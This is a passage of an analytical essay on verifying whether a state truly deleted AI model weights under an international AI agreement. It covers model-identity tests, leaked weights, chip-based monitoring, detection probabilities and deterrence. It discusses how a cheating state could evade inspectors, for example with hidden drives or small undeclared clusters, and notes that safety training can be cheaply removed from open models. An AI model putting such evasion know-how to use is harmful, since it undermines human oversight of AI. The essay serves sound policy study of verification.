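Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published a different kind of test in 2025, which collects many answers from a service and from a trusted copy of the model, then checks statistically whether both sets could have come from the same source. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had released. Possible reasons include rounding the weights to save money.

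That sensitivity is useful to a customer but a problem for State B. If State A's hidden copy had rounded weights or some extra training, a test for an exact match might miss it. State B needs a test that tolerates such changes, but a more tolerant test will also produce more false matches. If it wrongly matched 1 per cent of 10,000 unrelated services, State B would have 100 false leads to follow up.

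State B can't rely on the name a service gives its model. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 audit of unofficial resellers of access to leading AI models, reported that nearly half of its identity tests failed to confirm the advertised model. A service that passes off a cheap model as an expensive one could just as easily give a banned model a harmless name.

To use any of these tests, State B must collect the model's answers before deletion for comparison, because nobody can query the model after an honest deletion. A few thousand answers would take up only a few megabytes and would not let anyone rebuild the weights. State B could use them to repeat the test every month for years.

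State B can compare a downloaded file's hash with the hash of the original weights, but a rounded or slightly altered copy would not match. To detect such copies, State B would also have to run the downloaded model and test its answers.

None of this works for a service State B can't reach. A ministry that kept the model for its own analysts would not put it on a public website, so finding nothing mainly shows that nobody is using the model openly.

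### Weights that are already public

For some models, the claim that no copy exists is known to be false. In February 2023 Meta released the first Llama models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The French company Mistral confirmed that miqu was an older Mistral model with rounded weights, which an employee of one of its customers had leaked. Destroying every drive that either company owned would not have removed the copies other people had downloaded.

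Developers also publish weights on purpose. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train, the level above which their draft would ban new training. They note that many of these models have openly released weights, and that nobody can feasibly stop people from using them.

The draft therefore limits what people may do to old models. It counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as *post-training*, and bans post-training above 10²³ operations. The same limit appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence.

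Smaller changes would remain possible. Under the MIRI draft, training below 10²² operations needs no approval, and sixteen H100s can perform about that many operations in a week. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each *token* (a word or part of a word), so 10²² operations would be enough to train a trillion-weight model on about 1.7 billion tokens. Researchers have removed the safety training from open models using a tiny fraction of that many tokens.

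### Why the verification studies rely on chips

The main verification studies focus on having states account for their chips more than for their files. In a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues explain in a footnote that credibly showing that data has not been copied is "extremely difficult". Chips are physical objects, and nobody can develop or run a large model without them. Harack and colleagues also prefer controls on how states create models to controls on how states use them, because they expect agreements about the sources of power to last longer.

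MIRI gives a similar reason in its *Summary* of the draft agreement, published in May 2026, which calls software considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. AI chips, by contrast, depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept at a declared site. States must update their register of these chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off.

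The draft lets countries keep running existing AI models under supervision, partly to give them a reason to join. It also increases the number of copies, since states must give checkpoints of monitored training runs to the agreement's technical body on request. That body would then have weights that someone could steal or fail to delete.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, deliberately limit themselves to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide the problem into checking the uses that a state declares and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. For this they propose six layers of evidence:

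- security features built into the chips;
- devices that tap the traffic between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. It is unclear how well the last three layers would work, and this depends partly on how many accomplices a cheater needs and how loyal they are. Only those three layers could reveal a drive that nobody has connected to a chip.

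For weights that already exist, the studies offer more help with containing copies than with eliminating them. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2024 verification study, published in March 2026, again suggests keeping the weights secure in a small number of data centres. For State A's model, that raises the starting-date problem again.

### When a few chips are enough

The strongest argument against relying on chips is that training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to do the 10²⁴ operations at which the draft's ban begins. If the trend continued, after one year the same chips could train an equally capable model in about eight months, after two years in 81 days, and after three years in 27 days. Ordinary home computers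 would eventually be powerful enough to train one too.

Progress can also come in jumps. The *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, according to the same research. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. A cheater could also split one training run across many small sites. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty finding one with fewer than 100.

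Running an existing model takes even less hardware. The draft sets its limit in operations per second, but a large model first needs enough memory. Two servers with eight H100s each stay within the limit, and either one could hold the 500-gigabyte version of State A's model. State A could therefore run its hidden copy on hardware it never had to declare.

Controlling chips still limits how much State A could use the copy. Two servers might support an office of analysts, but they couldn't do the work of a large company or an army's planning staff. Inspectors had a similar upper limit on Iraq's missiles. This limit on State A would reassure State B if it feared being outproduced, but not if it feared a single weapon design or cyberattack, for which two servers might be enough.

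A hidden copy would also give State A a head start if the agreement collapsed. The draft requires any state that wants to leave to give a year's notice, during which the other members may take steps to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. They could remove its chips but could not be sure of removing its weights, so the state might only need to buy or rent new chips, without repeating the training.

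Scher and colleagues want an agreement before anyone trains a model that is dangerous simply to run, because controls on use would have to be more invasive than controls on training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. Their case for leaving old weights in circulation depends on that judgement and weakens with each more capable model trained before an agreement begins.

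## How much doubt remains, and how much is acceptable

To decide whether to keep honoring the agreement, State B needs to estimate the chance that State A kept a copy of the weights and judge how large a chance it can accept.

Suppose State B thinks before a search that there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden copy. A search that finds nothing lowers that to 1.1 per cent, by the formula for residual doubt, if it had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a hidden copy, but only to 8.2 per cent if it had a 20 per cent chance. The table also covers a second check and a State B that is more suspicious at the start.

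| Detection probability of each check | Prior 10%, one clean check | Prior 10%, two independent clean checks | Prior 50%, one clean check | Prior 50%, two independent clean checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 8.2% | 6.6% | 44% | 39% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either the prior or the detection probability for hidden model weights. The table does show how much the prior matters. A government that starts with 50 per cent doubt and carries out an excellent search still has 9 per cent doubt, about the same as a government that started at 10 per cent and never searched.

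### Checks that miss the same things

Weak checks add up slowly, even when they are independent. It takes about ten checks, each with a detection probability of 0.2, to match a single check with a probability of 0.9.

Real checks are often less independent than they look. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a secret data centre must be to escape detection. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building its size, so satellites can usually spot it. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units are like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only the outside of the building. Electricity records are a different kind of evidence, but millions of ordinary businesses each use about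 as much power as a site that small. All three methods fail on the container because it is small.

Suppose that if State A had kept a copy, there would be a one in four chance that it was on the declared site, and that any search team would find it there four times in five. Each team would then have a 20 per cent chance of finding a kept copy. Two teams together would have a 24 per cent chance, compared with 36 per cent for two independent checks. If State B initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that State A kept a copy, one clean search lowers that to 44 per cent and a second to 43. Because no team looks anywhere else, even a hundred clean searches would leave it at about 43 per cent.

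Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence that are "largely independent" for monitoring the use of thousands of chips. But the three technical layers would all miss data stored on a drive on a shelf, because they all monitor chips.

Doubt is greater when someone cheats deliberately, because they can choose where to hide the file. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, since a rational cheat will exploit it. Suppose inspectors would find a copy 90 per cent of the time on a declared server, 60 per cent if it left over the network and 2 per cent if someone carried it out on a memory card. The average is about 51 per cent, but inspectors would have only a 2 per cent chance of catching a competent cheat. The average makes more sense for a forgotten copy, because nobody chose its location to avoid inspectors,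 but it should still be weighted by how likely the copy is to be in each place.

### Where the probabilities could come from

Inspectors can calculate the probability of detecting a diversion of nuclear material because they know roughly how large their measurement errors are. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the IAEA's target at about 90 per cent for a significant diversion. The paper then applies that figure to secret enrichment plants, which seems unjustified, because a target for material that inspectors can measure is poor evidence about a plant they have never seen.

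Another method is to test a search on known examples. Koopmanschap and Barten tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, but the sample was small and the test did not include deliberately hidden sites. State B could run a similar exercise for files, in which one team hides a dummy file at a friendly company and another team searches for it. This would produce a usable estimate of *d* if the hiders had to keep the file on the premises. If they could take it home, the searchers would probably find nothing, which would confirm that *d* is close to zero.

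Track records are a third source of evidence. According to Baker, the strongest nuclear verification systems caught every known attempt at a serious violation, but there were at most a few such attempts. If there were three, a system that caught only 37 per cent of violations would still have had about a one in twenty chance of catching them all.

State B's prior that State A has kept a copy could start from how other states have behaved. Of the eight states that declared chemical weapons stockpiles, Syria and Libya left some weapons out of their declarations, and Russia may have too. That is two or three in eight, or 25 to 38 per cent. Eight cases are a very small sample, and the rate may be too low for State A, because a drive is much easier to hide than a bunker of shells. State B should then adjust the figure for what it knows about State A's record and motives.

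Intelligence agencies can also supply a prior, but they may disagree. Press cuttings in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a declassified file, describe a dispute over the number of Soviet SS-20 missiles. The Soviet Union declared 650, more than the 550 to 600 that the State Department and the CIA had estimated, but far fewer than the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of 1,000 to 1,200. Much depended on how many spare missiles analysts assumed for each launcher. According to unnamed sources in the New York City Tribune, the Defense Secretary asked the Defense Intelligence Agency's director to lower his estimate, and he refused. An official who trusted the CIA would have begun the inspections with little suspicion, while one who trusted the Defense Intelligence Agency would have been nearly sure that hundreds of missiles were missing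 from the list.

### What State B loses if it is wrong

The amount of doubt State B can accept depends on the stakes. Let *G* be what the agreement is worth to State B if State A really deleted the weights, and let *L* be what State B loses if State A secretly kept them, both compared with having no agreement. If *r* is the residual doubt, staying in the agreement is worth more than leaving when (1 − *r*)*G* is larger than *rL*, which means:

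**r < G / (G + L)**

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, State B can tolerate any doubt below 50 per cent. If the loss is nine times the gain, the limit is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times the gain, 1 per cent. Baker and colleagues mention that an inspector might consider 90 per cent confidence in compliance sufficient. To reach that level from a prior of 50 per cent, State B would need a search with a detection probability of about 0.89. A single search with a detection probability of 0.2 that found nothing would raise its confidence only to about 56 per cent.

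For most weapons, *L* grows with the amount hidden. Fifty hidden missiles would have been under 3 per cent of the 1,846 that the Soviet Union eliminated under the INF Treaty, and a few undeclared shells are a still smaller part of a chemical arsenal. A government can accept a fairly high chance of a violation that small. With model weights, hiding only a small fraction of the copies does not reduce *L* in the same way. If State A destroys 39 of its forty drives and hides one that holds a full copy, it still has the whole model and can copy it onto 39 new drives in a day.

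*L*, State B's loss if it trusts a cheating State A, is whatever State B gave up in return for the promised deletion. It is not the full harm State A could do with the model, because without an agreement State A would have the weights anyway, and openly. The loss may be modest if State B only lifted some trade restrictions. But if both states promised to delete their best models and only State B did so, State A would be the only one with such a model. Mutual deletion therefore needs much lower doubt than an agreement in which State B keeps its own weights.

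### Effective verification

American officials had to defend a treaty under which the Soviet Union might be hiding missiles. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, set out their standard in a December 1987 speech, reprinted in the CIA file. He said verification should ensure that the other side had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, and should detect such a violation in time to respond. He called this *effective verification*. It does not require finding every missile, which Nitze conceded nobody could guarantee.

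He was confident because he expected hidden missiles to lose their value. The Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. In Senate testimony the next month, he said that a secret force would survive only "at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability" (Belcher, 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*). William Colby, a former CIA director, told senators that the Soviet Union could hide a weapon or several, but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). George Shultz, who had ruled out 100 per cent verification, accepted the Soviet count of 650 SS-20s.

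Senator Jesse Helms argued that up to 300 more missiles might exist. Critics could also point to internal American assessments that satellites and other sensors had very little chance of finding a mobile missile the Soviet Union wanted to hide. If those assessments were right, the case for the treaty rested on the much better chance of detecting preparations to use one. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* also objected that catching a violation achieves little if governments then do nothing. The conservative think tank claimed that the United States had failed to react effectively to Soviet violations since 1961.

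Most of Nitze's reasoning does not carry over to weights. A stored file doesn't become unreliable, because State A can compare its hash with the original every year and copy it to a new drive when the old one wears out. State A tested the model before the supposed deletion, and the staff who ran it then can run it again. The bases are the only sign Nitze listed with a close equivalent, which is the chips needed to run the model.

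Keeping a copy of the weights would be militarily significant only if State A used it on a large scale. A secret site with 10,000 H100s could run 1,250 copies of the 500-gigabyte version of State A's model, and inspectors would probably find it if State A made no effort to hide it. If State A did try to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 1,000 chips could run 125 copies and would have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

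Koopmanschap and Barten also offer a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips produced, the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This limit offers little reassurance, because eight chips can run a copy.

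### Finding the copy in time

The other half of Nitze's standard is time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this to a pause on AI development between two rival states, using an example in which one is six months behind. If the trailing state secretly resumed research while the leader stayed paused, it would catch up in 12 months. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so after a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

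Gan gives each state a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If *q* is the chance of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay when:

**1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5**

This holds when *q* is at least about 32 per cent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers monitoring devices for AI chips, also finds that deterrence may not require near-certain detection. In its example, cheating would seem rational to a state only if it believed that cheating gave it 3 to 1 odds of winning the AI race. Both results depend on assumed payoffs, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of them.

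A check can therefore deter cheating even if a clean result does little to reassure a sceptic. If the prior probability of cheating is 50 per cent, a clean check with a detection probability of 0.32 lowers it only to about 40 per cent. But if half of all states would cheat without checks, and the threat of detection deters four out of five of those, the prior falls to 10 per cent and a clean check lowers it to about 7. Deterrence accounts for most of the fall from 50 per cent to 7.

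Weights are a problem because the window for responding to cheating may be short. A state that has kept a copy can load the 500-gigabyte version from an ordinary hard drive in about 42 minutes, so State B has only as long to respond as State A then needs to do harm. In Gan's model, deterrence requires inspectors to make discoveries at an average interval of no more than 2.6 times the window. With 12 months to respond, one discovery every 31 months is enough. With one month, they need one every 2.6 months, and with one day, one every 2.6 days. The states in Gan's example wouldn't pay for more than about one discovery every 18 months, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

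To run much of its economy with the copy, State A would need a large number of chips and probably many months, so State B might have time to react. But a cyberattack planned by using the copy on two servers could be over before anyone noticed the servers.

### Whether old weights lose their value

Hidden weights don't decay, but better models could overtake them. The best evidence on how fast this happens comes from open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. That gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. The lag is longer for cyber abilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the leading open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had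 reached six or seven months earlier.

*How far behind are open models* compares public and private test results and concludes that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. It adds that poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the lag on private tests. If the true lag is eight months, a state that secretly kept the world's best model in January would by September have a model comparable to what anyone could download.

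This is a fair reason for State B to worry less about an old copy, if it fears falling behind. Baker and colleagues similarly doubt that any agreement can keep a given level of ability out of reach indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They suggest using verification to hold back the newest abilities long enough for governments to understand them and prepare defences.

But the lag measures how long State A's copy stays exclusive, not how long it stays dangerous. If a model can help someone design a pathogen in January, it can still do so in December. By then an open model may be able to help too, which would give State B more people to worry about. Cyber abilities probably age faster than biological ones, because defenders can use newer models to find and repair the software flaws that an old one would exploit, but they can't repair human biology in the same way.

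Model weights also would not become outdated quickly under an agreement that halts training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop new training runs above a fixed size. If all states complied, a model four months ahead of the best open one when the halt began would still be four months ahead five years later. A hidden copy might even become more useful. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during a pause. If State A's secret supply grew at that rate, it could run the copy with 16 times as much computing power after two years.

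So the argument from ageing is weakest under a halt on developing new models, when State B most needs the deletion to be real. The argument is strongest if rivals keep developing new models, but then deleting an old one achieves little anyway.

### The honest holder

Even if State A did delete every copy, State B's doubt harms State A, which can't remove it. Such doubt harmed Iraq for years over weapons it had largely destroyed.

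Suppose 100 states announce that they have deleted a dangerous model, and 90 are telling the truth. State B keeps sanctions on any state it thinks is more than 5 per cent likely to have kept a copy. If no check can find a well-hidden drive, State B's estimate for each state remains at 10 per cent, and all 100 stay under sanctions. The 90 honest states gain nothing from further inspections. The sanctions also give no state a reason to be honest, because they apply equally to states that kept the model.

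Baker and colleagues write that when evidence about AI computing is ambiguous, inspectors might ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, demand more intrusive checks, have some or all of the state's AI chips switched off, or impose part of a penalty. They expect a closer investigation either to produce clearer evidence or, if it doesn't, to settle the matter at least partly. That is reasonable for a data centre, which inspectors can search from end to end, but inspectors following up a rumour of a hidden drive would never run out of places to look.

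Escalation is expensive for an innocent state. At $2 an hour per chip, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off 10,000 H100s costs $14.4 million a month. The shutdown would assure State B that nobody was running the model on those chips, but it wouldn't show whether a copy was stored on a drive elsewhere. Refusing is also risky, because inspectors might treat it as evidence of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, but an honest state may have good reason to refuse, such as protecting military secrets.

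State B may also protect itself by secretly keeping a copy of its own model, which would leave an honest State A as the only party without one. If State A expects this, it has a reason to do the same, even if it signed the agreement in good faith. Suspicion on each side would therefore make the other side more likely to keep a copy.

An agreement could limit the damage by penalizing things that an honest holder can avoid or explain, such as missing chips, unexplained computing time or evidence that someone is using the model. Baker and colleagues cite experience from arms control to support a standing commission of experts that would deal with ambiguous findings promptly. State A could answer questions about its chips with records and inspections, and it would not have to keep answering for a copy that doesn't exist. However, a state that hid a drive and never used it would go unpunished.
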